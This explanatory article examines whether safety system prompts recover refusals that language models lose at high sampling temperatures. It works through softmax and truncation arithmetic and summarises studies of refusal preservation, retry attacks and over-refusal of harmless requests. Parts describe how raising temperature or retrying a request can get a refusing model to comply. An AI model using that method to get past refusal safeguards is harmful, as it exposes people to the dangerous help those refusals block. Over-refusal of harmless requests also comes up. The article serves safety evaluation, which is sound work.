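# Whether safety system prompts restore refusals lost to high-temperature sampling

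## Temperature, system prompts and refusal

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each piece is. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, but the training works less well at some temperatures than at others. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran seven models at a temperature of 2. On average, a model still gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% of the requests it had refused without randomness. It responded to the rest with either readable text that did not refuse or text too garbled to classify.

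The business that runs a service on top of a model, its operator, can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every user's message. The operator can use it to ask for safe behaviour, and the question is whether this restores the refusals lost at high temperature. An operator could lower the temperature instead, so the question matters mostly to people who want varied text and dependable refusals from the same model.

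### From scores to words

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of a model family from Alibaba, a token covers three to four characters of English on average, and the Qwen vocabulary holds 151,646 of them. The word "tokenization" takes two, "token" and "ization". At each step the model reads all the tokens so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$ and $T$ as the temperature, it is

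$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could follow "The sky is": "blue" with a score of 5, "clear" with 3 and "falling" with 1. At T=1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Raising T to 2 changes them to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which keeps the order the same but makes "falling" more than five times as likely. At T=0.5 the probability of "blue" rises to 98.2%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so one unlikely token near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

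As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. The formula is undefined at T=0, so software implements that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

The software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so a new seed gives a new draw. To measure how steady a refusal is, researchers run the same request under several seeds. The flip rate is the share of requests whose safety label changes between these runs. The seed should have no effect under greedy decoding (T=0), but Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, still found flip rates of about 5% to 12%, depending on the model. Larsen attributes these flips to small differences in graphics processor arithmetic and to noise in the language model that assigned the labels.

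Most systems also remove unlikely tokens before they draw. This is truncation, and the common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, whatever their probabilities.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), the paper on min-p, writes its threshold as $p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\text{max}}$, where the user sets the first factor and the second is the probability of the likeliest token. With a base of 0.1 and the T=1 figures above, the threshold is 8.7%, and "falling" drops out. Had the likeliest token had a probability of only 5%, the threshold would have been 0.5% and many more tokens would have stayed in. After the cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. (The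 result can depend on whether it truncates before or after it divides by T.)

### Why anyone turns the temperature up

Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling tend to produce bland, repetitive text. Fiction writers want more variety, and so do people who have a model attempt one problem many times. In self-consistency, for example, the model works through a problem repeatedly and the final answer is the one that most attempts reach. Repeated attempts help little if they are all alike.

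For a long time, high temperatures had little practical use because they produced incoherent or repetitive text that was neither a usable answer nor a refusal. Raising the temperature makes the very many tokens that make no sense in context more probable. Top-p offers limited protection because, as *Top-H Decoding* (2025) explains, the probabilities can become so flat that a set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p includes very improbable ones. Min-p works better because its threshold adjusts to the model's confidence at each step, although it uses only the top token's probability and ignores how probability is distributed among the others.

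A pilot by Howard and colleagues shows how much the truncation rule matters. They sampled ten replies to each of 2,650 prompts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using its default truncation, top-p of 0.9 alone. Their detector flagged 70.5% of the replies as degenerate at T=1.5 and 99.97% at T=2. They then switched this model to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to how evenly the probability is spread, and the text stayed coherent. The other six models kept their default or recommended settings, which all combine top-p with a top-k limit of 20 or 64 tokens. That hard limit probably explains why they needed no such change.

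Truncation therefore made temperatures of 1.5 to 2 usable, but it also made them a safety problem, because replies to harmful requests may now be fluent enough to help someone rather than garbled and useless.

### What the model receives as a system prompt

A chat model reads its instructions and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, builds this sequence from messages that each have a role. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the prompt guide for that model, lists a system role for rules, guidelines and other context, a user role for the person's message and an assistant role for the model's reply. The template marks the start and end of each message with control tokens, which represent structure rather than words. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A system prompt is therefore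 earlier text in the same sequence, and it can influence the reply only by changing the scores, which the software then divides by T as with any other prompt.

The chat template determines what happens when the operator supplies no system message. Hugging Face's article *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 series has a default system prompt. The template, printed in full in a change to a Hugging Face repository, *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, confirms this. If the first message has the system role, the template copies in the operator's text. Otherwise it inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

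That sentence is a minimal prompt, meaning a system prompt with no safety content, and Qwen2.5 uses it whenever the operator sends no system message. The operator's own text replaces the default, so an experiment that compares "no system prompt" with a safety prompt both adds the safety wording and removes the sentence about Qwen. To get an empty system block, the operator has to send an empty system message. Qwen3, the next generation, has no default text. A study that sends no system message to either model is therefore comparing a minimal prompt on Qwen2.5 with no system text on Qwen3.

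SambaNova's *Chat templates* reprints the template for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always includes a system block. The block starts with two lines that give the model's knowledge cutoff, December 2023, and "today's" date, which defaults to 26 July 2024. Any text from the operator follows. Without operator text, the block contains only those two lines, which don't mention a helpful assistant or safety.

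An update added these lines to the template. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, the Hugging Face user yuchenlin compared the template before and after the update and asked whether the addition was deliberate. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, another user, rstaruch, raised the same point about a related model, and a member of Meta's Llama team confirmed that the lines are intended and that the 3.1 Instruct models have them too. Two laboratories that downloaded Llama 3.1 at different times may therefore have tested different prompts but described them in the same way.

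The serving software can also change the text. Ollama, a program for running models locally, gives an example template for Meta's Llama 3 family that has no date lines and writes a system block only if the operator provides one. When a paper reports "no system prompt", readers need to know the model, the template version and the serving software to work out what text the model received.

### Three prompts for a pharmacy

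Imagine a retail pharmacy that puts a chat assistant on its website. Its operator could write the system prompt in at least three ways. The minimal prompt is one sentence:

> You are a helpful assistant.

A generic safety prompt asks for safe behaviour in general terms and would suit almost any service:

> You are a helpful assistant. Answer safely and responsibly. Refuse any request that could lead to illegal activity or to harm to a person.

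A deployment-specific safety prompt states the purpose of this one service, what it must decline and how:

> You are the assistant for a retail pharmacy. Answer questions about opening hours, prescriptions and the correct use of medicines. Decline requests for ways to overdose, to misuse a medicine or to obtain one without the prescription it needs. Decline anything unrelated to the pharmacy. When you decline, begin with "I can't help with that" and offer to put the customer in touch with a pharmacist.

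The deployment-specific prompt is more detailed than the generic safety prompt. It also specifies the opening words of a refusal, which the model samples first, and tells the assistant to decline more kinds of requests. Under both prompts, the assistant should refuse to write a threatening letter, but under the deployment-specific prompt it should also refuse to give a cake recipe. Counting these refusals together would make the service's narrow scope look like an improvement in safety.

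Both safety prompts risk causing over-refusal, where the assistant declines harmless requests. For example, the assistant should tell a parent how much paracetamol a child can safely take, but it might refuse because the question shares much of its vocabulary with one about overdose.

### Who can set the temperature

OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers change the temperature at all on several of their strong models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from a request unless its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so customers cannot change their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, so developers can keep the setting if they turn reasoning off. The same rule removes access to token probabilities, so when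 reasoning is on, outside researchers also cannot see how close a model came to choosing a different word.

This arrangement predates GPT-6. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows it for GPT-5.2. Polymech's *OpenAI Temperature Compatibility Reference*, a third-party record of trial requests, lists a working temperature range of 0 to 2 for earlier models without reasoning, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

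Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 describes stricter limits. The API rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, as it already did for Claude Opus 4.7. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either temperature or top-p but, according to Anthropic, not both in one request.

OpenRouter, a reseller that gives developers access to models from many companies, silently ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 rather than rejecting the request. A researcher who tried to test the model at T=1.5 through OpenRouter would get replies at the default temperature and might conclude that temperature doesn't affect its refusals.

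Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no such limits. Whoever runs the model controls the sampler and can choose any temperature and truncation rule. All the models that Howard and colleagues and Larsen tested are open-weight. In practice, lost refusals are a problem for operators of these models and for customers of the commercial models that still accept a temperature setting. If an operator lets the public set the temperature, a user with a harmful request can raise it on purpose.

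### Two meanings of "restore"

Suppose the pharmacy's operator collects 100 harmful requests. With the minimal prompt, the model refuses 90 of them under greedy decoding and 80 at T=2. With a safety prompt, it refuses 90 at T=2. (These figures are invented.) In one sense, the safety prompt has restored the lost refusals, since the total is back to 90.

But the safety prompt will also have changed what the model does under greedy decoding. Suppose the model now refuses all 100 requests with greedy decoding. It still loses ten refusals at high temperature, as it did without the prompt, so the prompt has only raised the starting point. On the other reading of "restore", the prompt must reduce the loss caused by temperature, and here it has not.

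A system prompt can also reduce the effect of temperature without bringing refusals back to their original level. For example, a weaker prompt might give 91 refusals under greedy decoding and 87 at T=2. Raising the temperature then removes four refusals instead of ten, but the total at T=2 is still below the original 90. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs all four refusal rates, one for each prompt at each temperature.

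Totals also don't show which requests the model refused. The 90 it refuses under the safety prompt may not be the same 90 it refused at first. Howard and colleagues therefore track individual requests, using a measure called greedy-refusal preservation. It is the share of requests refused under greedy decoding that still get a coherent refusal under sampling.

The refusal rate at the temperature the pharmacy uses matters most to the pharmacy, because that rate determines how many harmful requests get an answer. How far refusals drop as temperature rises matters more to someone who wants to know whether the prompt counteracts temperature or only makes the model refuse more at every setting.

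## What the arithmetic of sampling predicts

The pharmacy's operator can work out part of the answer without running the assistant, using a simple model of a reply's first token. The model and its scores are invented for illustration.

### Two ways to begin a reply

Suppose a customer sends a harmful request and only two tokens can open the reply: "Sorry", which begins a refusal, and "Sure", which begins an answer. The refusal margin, m, is the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". With two tokens, the softmax reduces to

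$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

With a margin of 4, the assistant refuses 98.2% of the time at T=1 and 88.1% at T=2. Under greedy decoding it always refuses, because "Sorry" has the higher score.

Now suppose a safety prompt raises the margin by an amount D:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m+D)/T}}$$

The assistant computes its scores before the software applies the temperature, so for the first token m and D are the same at every T. But the software divides their sum by T, so doubling T halves the prompt's contribution along with the original margin. These are the refusal probabilities for a request with a margin of 4:

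| | T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 98.2% | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| Safety prompt, D=2 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Safety prompt, D=4 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

At T=2, the prompt with D=2 recovers most of the loss but not all of it. To get back to the T=1 level, (m+D)/T must be at least m, which means

$$D \geq (T-1)\,m$$

At T=2, the prompt has to add as much as the original margin, which is 4 here. At T=1.5 it has to add half as much, or 2, and at T=3 it has to add twice as much, or 8.

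This rule has an odd consequence. A request with a margin of 8 needs D=8 at T=2, although the assistant already refuses it 98.2% of the time at that temperature without any safety prompt. An operator would probably care more about reaching some fixed refusal rate, q. That takes

$$D \geq T \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - m$$

For a 99% refusal rate at T=2, the margin plus the prompt's contribution, D, must equal 9.2. A request with a margin of 4 therefore needs D=5.2, and one with a margin of 8 needs D=1.2. In this two-token case, no finite D reaches the 100% refusal rate of greedy decoding, so a prompt cannot fully restore the refusals lost to sampling.

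Whether the prompt counteracts temperature depends on the unit of measurement. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the refusal rate by 10.1 percentage points without the prompt but by only 4.5 with it (D=2), so the prompt seems to protect against high temperature. Measured in odds, the prompt seems weaker at high temperature, because it multiplies the odds of refusal by 7.4 at T=1 but only by 2.7 at T=2. Both descriptions are correct. The refusal rate is already close to 100% at T=1, so the prompt can add fewer percentage points there than at T=2. A smaller percentage-point drop under a safety prompt therefore does not show that the prompt does anything special at high temperature.

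A user can also try more than once. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts at T=2 have a 71.9% chance of producing at least one "Sure" when the margin is 4. D=2 reduces this to 38.5%, and D=4 to 16.6%. A prompt that looks adequate on single replies may still leave a user who keeps trying with a good chance of getting a "Sure".

### More ways to comply than to refuse

Refusals tend to start with the same few words, as Howard and colleagues found for Qwen2.5. Answers can start with many different words, such as "Sure", "Here", "First", "To", or the opening word of a recipe or a letter. Raising the temperature shifts probability toward the type of response with more possible first words, in this case answers.

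Suppose five complying tokens equally share the 1.8% probability that "Sure" had at T=1. Each token's score is then 5.6 below that of "Sorry" instead of 4. The assistant still refuses 98.2% of the time at T=1, but at T=2 it refuses only 76.8% of the time, compared with 88.1% with a single complying token. A prompt with D=2 raises this to 90.0%, and returning to 98.2% now requires D=5.6.

Two requests with the same refusal rate at T=1 can therefore have different refusal rates at T=2, so an operator can't predict the effect of temperature from the T=1 rate alone.

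### The rest of the vocabulary

A real vocabulary also contains many tokens that make no sense as the start of a reply. We can represent them by adding 100,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a score of −14, to the earlier example of one refusing token with a score of 4 and one complying token with a score of 0.

At T=1 the extra tokens have a combined probability of only 0.15%, and the assistant refuses 98.1% of the time. That combined probability rises to 36.5% at T=1.5 and 91.6% at T=2, where most replies would start with nonsense. Refusal falls to 7.4% at T=2, but compliance also falls, to 1.0%.

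A safety prompt can do little about this. With D=2, refusal at T=2 rises only to 17.9%, because the prompt has to outweigh the combined probability of 100,000 other tokens, not just that of "Sure". Restoring the T=1 level would take D=12.9, compared with D=4 in the two-token case.

The same thing happens with real scores. *Turning Up the Heat* gives next-token probabilities after a sentence about rainbows that ends with "dispersion of". At T=1, "light" has 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, which leaves 0.4% for everything else. At T=3, "light" has 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and everything else 57.5%. A refusal as close to certain as "light" would lose probability in a similar way.

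The figures also confirm the two-token formula, which uses only the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If "light" and "sunlight" were the only options at T=3, the formula would give "light" about 80.9%. The paper reports the same figure for min-p, which removes all the other tokens listed in the paper.

### Truncation and the order of operations

Truncation removes most of these irrelevant tokens, but the rules differ in how well they do this and what else they remove. Their effect depends heavily on whether the software truncates before or after dividing the logits by T.

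Applying temperature before or after top-k makes no difference, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. With k=20, the refusing token, the complying token and 18 irrelevant ones remain. At T=2, the assistant refuses 87.9% of the time without a safety prompt and 95.2% with one (D=2), almost exactly as in the two-token case.

The effect of top-p depends heavily on whether the software applies it before or after the temperature. If the temperature comes first, at T=2 and p=0.9, top-p has to keep about 89,000 of the 100,000 irrelevant tokens to reach 90% of the probability, and refusal rises only from 7.4% to 8.2%. If top-p comes first, "Sorry" alone has more than 90%, so top-p removes every other token and the assistant refuses at any temperature.

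Min-p with a base of 0.1 removes the irrelevant tokens whether it runs before or after temperature scaling, but the order affects whether it also removes "Sure". When temperature scaling comes first, at T=2 and without the safety prompt, "Sure" is 0.135 times as likely as "Sorry". This ratio is above the threshold of 0.1, so "Sure" stays and the assistant refuses 88.1% of the time. The safety prompt (D=2) lowers the ratio to 0.050, so min-p removes "Sure" and the assistant always refuses. When min-p comes first, the ratio is 0.018 even without the safety prompt, so the assistant always refuses with or without it.

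The table gives refusal at T=2 for the request with a margin of 4.

| Truncation rule | No safety prompt | Safety prompt, D=2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 17.9% |
| Top-p 0.9, temperature first | 8.2% | 19.9% |
| Top-k 20, either order | 87.9% | 95.2% |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature first | 88.1% | 100% |
| Min-p 0.1, truncation first | 100% | 100% |
| Top-p 0.9, truncation first | 100% | 100% |

Depending on the rule and the order, then, the same prompt can be nearly useless, moderately helpful, completely effective or unnecessary.

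The 100% for min-p with temperature first needs some care. Min-p removes the complying token once

$$m + D > T \ln\frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

With a base of 0.1 at T=2, the cutoff is 4.6. For a request with a margin of 4, a prompt that adds only 0.7 would therefore make refusal certain. The refusal rate jumps from 90.9% just below the cutoff to 100% just above it, so a small change in a prompt's wording could produce a large change in measured safety. The benefit can also vanish at a higher temperature. At T=3 the cutoff is 6.9, so "Sure" can still be sampled even with D=2, and the refusal rate is back at 88.1%.

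### Which order the software uses

Common programs differ on this. The documentation of vLLM, a program that serves open-weight models to many users at once, lists temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. *Turning Up the Heat* reports that Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used programming library, also applies temperature before min-p. *toppminp*, the documentation of a sampling module from the software company Modular, gives the same order.

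llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, does the opposite. According to Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, its server applies top-k, top-p and min-p in that order, then temperature last. The defaults are top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 and temperature 0.8. The operator can change the order with a single option.

Under these defaults, top-p removes "Sure" at any temperature if the margin is above about 2.9. The assistant therefore always refuses a request with a margin of 4, but at T=2 it refuses one with a margin of 2 only 73.1% of the time. A safety prompt with D=2 would lift the second request above the cutoff and make refusal certain. So on llama.cpp, a prompt should help most with weaker refusals, because truncation already makes the strong ones certain.

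Howard and colleagues served their models with vLLM, which applies temperature before top-p, so the top-p filter acted on probabilities that were already flattened. That fits the collapse of Llama 3.1 into degenerate output under top-p alone. If the arithmetic is right, the same model with the same top-p setting should stay much more coherent and lose fewer refusals on llama.cpp. The losses they measured may not apply to operators who use different software.

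The truncation settings also differ between models. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 used a top-p of 0.8, while Qwen3.8 and the three Gemma models used 0.95. Suppose the software applies the top-k limit and then top-p, both after the temperature. At T=2, a top-p of 0.8 removes the complying token once the margin passes 2.8, while a top-p of 0.95 removes it only above 5.9. With a margin of 4, the assistant would always refuse under the Qwen2.5 settings and refuse 88.1% of the time under the Gemma settings. Some of the difference between models in such a study could therefore come from truncation rather than from how firmly each model refuses.

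Most software doesn't truncate first, even though doing so protects refusals so well, because it also removes much of the variety that people want from a high temperature. *Turning Up the Heat* gives an example from a fantasy story, in which the next word after "The battle that ensued" could be "was" (70.3% at T=1), "lasted" (9.5%), "between" (6.2%) or several others. When the sampler applies temperature first, at T=3, min-p keeps all six words in the example, and "was" has a probability of only 18.5%. If the sampler truncated first with a base of 0.1, the threshold would be 7.0%, so only "was" and "lasted" would remain, and "was" would still come up about two times in three.

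Some newer truncation rules are designed to keep the same tokens at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) sorts tokens by score and removes those below a pronounced drop. After "The capital of France is", it keeps only "Paris" at both T=1 and T=5, while the other rules in the comparison keep varying numbers of irrelevant tokens. After the vaguer "The next word could be", it keeps eight tokens. For a refusal, such a rule should act much like truncation before temperature. It would remove "Sure" only if the drop came directly after "Sorry", and there might be no drop there if the harmful request gave the two tokens similar scores.

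### Requests the assistant would otherwise answer

For some harmful requests the margin is negative, so the assistant answers them under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature makes refusal more likely for these requests, because it moves the probabilities of refusing and answering towards 50%. With a margin of −1 and only two possible tokens, the assistant refuses 26.9% of the time at T=1 and 37.8% at T=2.

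A safety prompt with D=2 moves this margin from −1 to +1. Under greedy decoding, the assistant goes from always answering to always refusing. At T=2, however, this new refusal appears only 62.2% of the time. An operator who tests the prompt with greedy decoding and then runs the service at T=2 would see a gain of 100 percentage points in the test but only 24 in practice.

At a margin of +1, the complying token has 0.37 times the probability of the refusing token even at T=1, so min-p with a base of 0.1 keeps the complying token whether truncation comes before or after temperature scaling. To make refusal certain, the prompt's D would have to exceed 3.3 with truncation first, or 5.6 with temperature first at T=2.

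Fragile new refusals can also distort greedy-refusal preservation. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful requests, half have a margin of 6 and half have a margin of −1, and a safety prompt adds 2 to each margin. Without the prompt, the assistant refuses 50 of the requests under greedy decoding and keeps 95.3% of those refusals at T=2. With the prompt, it refuses all 100 under greedy decoding and keeps 80.2% at T=2. Preservation drops by 15 points even though every request is more likely to be refused, and total refusals at T=2 rise from about 67 to 80.

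The drop occurs because the prompt added 50 weak refusals to the group being averaged. An experimenter can avoid this by tracking only the 50 requests that the assistant refused without the prompt. With the prompt, preservation of those refusals rises from 95.3% to 98.2%.

Harmless requests have negative margins too, and the safety prompt will probably raise some of those as well. Suppose a parent asks about a child's dose of paracetamol, and the prompt raises the margin from −4 to −2 (D=2). Under greedy decoding the assistant answers in both cases, so a greedy test would find no over-refusal. At T=2, however, the refusal rate rises from 11.9% to 26.9%. If min-p of 0.1 is applied before temperature, the rate rises from zero to 26.9%, because min-p removes the refusing token without the safety prompt but keeps it with the prompt.

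### Where the illustration stops

The largest simplification is the assumption that the first token determines whether the reply is a refusal. There is evidence that this is determined early, but a reply can also depart from a refusal at the second or third token. If it could do so at each of the first four tokens, with a margin of 4 each time, the small losses would accumulate, and 93.0% of refusals would survive at T=1 and 60.2% at T=2. A prompt's small gains would accumulate too, so with a prompt that added D=2 to the margin at every token, 82.3% would survive at T=2.

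A reply that departs from the most likely wording can still be a refusal. At T=2, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those were still worded as refusals. A reply can also begin with "Sure" and then decline, though the illustration would count it as compliance. The assistant reads the system prompt at every step, so the prompt could make these later refusals more likely. The two-token formula leaves out this effect, so it may underestimate how much a real prompt helps at high temperature.

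D probably also varies between requests. A deployment-specific prompt that mentions overdoses may add a lot to the margin for a question about overdoses and almost nothing to the margin for a request to write a threatening letter. A prompt that adds most where the margin is already high would look strong on average but recover few of the refusals that temperature puts at risk.

Other sampling settings, such as a repetition penalty, can also interfere. This penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and vLLM counts tokens in the prompt as well as the reply. The pharmacy's deployment-specific prompt quotes the words "I can't help with that", so the penalty could slightly lower the scores of the tokens the operator wants the assistant to begin with. Only a test could settle whether this outweighs the benefit of the instruction.

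Anyone who runs an open-weight model can measure m and D by reading the log-probabilities of a refusing and a complying opening, with and without the safety prompt. This works because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. By default, vLLM computes log-probabilities from the scores before it applies the temperature, so the difference is m at any T. According to a comment in its source code, an earlier version of the sampler used the scores after temperature, which gives m/T. With that version, D would appear half as large at T=2, and an experimenter could mistake this rescaling for a weaker effect of the safety prompt.

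## Experiments that raise the temperature

Several researchers have raised the temperature on real models and measured how refusals changed. None of them compared system prompts, so their results show only how many lost refusals a safety prompt would have to restore.

### How many refusals disappear

Howard and colleagues tested the highest temperatures. They posted their study in July 2026 and revised it on 5 October, and the figures here come from the revision. The study mainly presents a decoding method that protects refusals, but it also gives results for ordinary sampling, its baseline.

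They put 2,650 requests to seven open-weight models, which should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350. Most of the requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and state what the user wants without trying to trick the model. The rest come from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, and XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

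Each model first answered every request once under greedy decoding. Three smaller language models trained to classify unsafe text then labelled each reply, and the researchers used the majority label. Depending on the model, between 1,107 and 1,313 requests received a refusal. The researchers then sampled ten replies to each request, one per seed, at T=1, T=1.5 and T=2, and checked whether the refusals persisted.

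On average across the models and test sets, the models preserved 96.8% of their refusals from greedy decoding at T=1, 95.1% at T=1.5 and 91.9% at T=2. About two fifths of the loss at T=2 was already present at T=1, where the software leaves the model's scores unchanged. The table gives the percentages for WildJailbreak, the largest of the three test sets.

| Model | T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
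| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.0% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% |

Llama 3.1 has the steadiest refusals at T=1 but only the fourth steadiest at T=2, because most of its loss comes between T=1.5 and T=2. Qwen3.8 has a similar drop at high temperatures. An operator who compared these models at T=1 would therefore rank them wrongly for a service that runs at T=2.

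Qwen3.8 is the largest of the seven models and loses the most refusals, so larger models don't necessarily hold up better as temperature rises. Truncation probably doesn't explain its losses. Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-12B both used a top-p of 0.95, and Gemma-4-12B kept far more of its refusals despite a looser top-k limit (64 tokens rather than 20).

Some of the lost refusals were garbled text rather than answers. The judges label such text unreliably, so the researchers also ran a detector that flags text if it is repetitive, contains too few dictionary words, or has a very low probability under a small language model. In the main experiment, where Llama 3.1 used p-less sampling instead of its default truncation, the highest rate of garbled output for any combination of model and test set was 7.18%, for Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak. Garbled text may therefore account for a good part of the 16% of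 refusals this model lost there.

Preservation covers only the requests that a model refused under greedy decoding. The share of all harmful requests that it refuses can look quite different:

| Harmful requests refused | Greedy | T=2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, JailbreakBench | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, XSTest | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, WildJailbreak | 88.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, JailbreakBench | 95.0% | 95.0% |
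| Gemma-4-12B, XSTest | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, WildJailbreak | 76.9% | 75.7% |

Temperature barely affects how often Gemma-4-12B refuses, but even at T=2 it refuses fewer of the harmful WildJailbreak requests than Qwen3.8 does, because it refused fewer to begin with.

The overall refusal rate can even rise with temperature. On XSTest at T=2, Gemma-4-E2B lost 5.5% of its greedy refusals but refused 85.1% of the harmful requests, up from 83.5% under greedy decoding. When sampled, it must have refused some harmful requests that it did not refuse under greedy decoding. The two-token formula predicts this for requests with a negative refusal margin.

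Across the seven models, 943 of the 8,512 greedy refusals, or about one in nine, were mistaken refusals of harmless requests. These seem much more likely to be lost at high temperature. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5 at T=2 lost about 7% of its refusals of harmful requests and more than a quarter of its refusals of harmless ones. Its overall loss of 9% therefore overstates the damage to safety, because part of it is a reduction in over-refusal. A safety prompt that restored every lost refusal would also restore the mistaken ones.

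### How the wording of refusals changes

Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests with "I'm sorry, but I". Howard and colleagues took the harmful requests from all three test sets that Qwen2.5 had refused and sorted its sampled replies to them by wording.

| Qwen2.5's sampled replies | T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
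| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Degenerate or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between T=1 and T=2, the share of standard refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", falls by 25 percentage points, but the share of refusals of any kind falls by only about three, from 95.6% to 92.5%. Refusals without a standard opening include replies that explain why the request is illegal or advise against it without apologizing.

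The simplest way to count refusals, searching each reply for a list of stock phrases, would have exaggerated the effect of temperature here about eightfold. It would also bias comparisons between system prompts. The pharmacy's deployment-specific prompt, for example, tells the assistant to begin refusals with "I can't help with that". If this makes refusals more uniform at high temperature, a phrase search would find more of them even if the assistant declined no more requests than before.

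Language-model judges avoid this problem but have others. Three of the researchers labelled 50 of the replies by hand, and the panel of judges agreed with the human majority on 45. In each of the other five cases, the panel and one researcher labelled the reply a refusal, while the other two researchers did not. Two of these five replies declined requests about things that don't exist, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records.

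The panel may therefore be counting too many replies as refusals. If it makes this mistake most often with unusual wording, which becomes more common as the temperature rises, the true loss of refusals at T=2 is larger than reported. Fifty replies, with garbled ones excluded, are too few to settle this.

### Ten attempts at the same request

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. At T=2 the average chance of losing a refusal is about 8%. If every request had this same chance on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be

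$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\%$$

The measured figures are much lower. Howard and colleagues took the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding and measured the share for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. At T=2, this share averaged 23%, ranging from 14.5% for Gemma-4-12B to 38.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. At T=1, it ranged from 3.2% to 17.2%.

The main reason is probably that failures are concentrated in a minority of requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the model always refuses 80 and fails to refuse each of the other 20 in 40% of attempts. The average failure rate is 8%. Over ten attempts, each of those 20 has a 99.4% chance of at least one failure, so about 20% of all requests fail at least once. If every request had the same 8% failure rate, the share would be 57%. Any variation between requests lowers this share, because repeated failures on the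 same request count only once.

A smaller part of the gap comes from how the researchers count replies. The 8% includes garbled replies, but the ten-attempt figure doesn't count them as successes for the user. This probably helps explain why Qwen3.8 loses slightly more refusals per sample than Gemma-4-E4B (15% versus 13% over the three test sets) but has fewer requests where the user succeeds at least once in ten attempts (28.4% versus 38.2%).

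Most refusals hold across ten attempts at T=2, but a user who keeps retrying the other requests may almost always get the model to comply eventually. A safety prompt would need to raise the refusal margin on those requests in particular.

Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a model to comply, using temperatures from 0 to 1. The estimate covers the 454 combinations of request and model, out of about 3,500, in which at least one of 20 replies fully complied. Within that group, the median expected number of attempts was two, and 69% of the combinations yielded compliance within five attempts. An expected two attempts means that the model complies about half the time, so it did not firmly refuse the typical request in this group.

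### Instability, lost refusals and harmful output

Larsen mainly studies a different quantity, the flip rate. The study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 plainly worded harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance (a hedged answer with warnings) or full compliance.

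The average flip rate, the share of requests that did not get the same label on all five runs, rose from 7.8% at T=0 to 19.4% at T=1.

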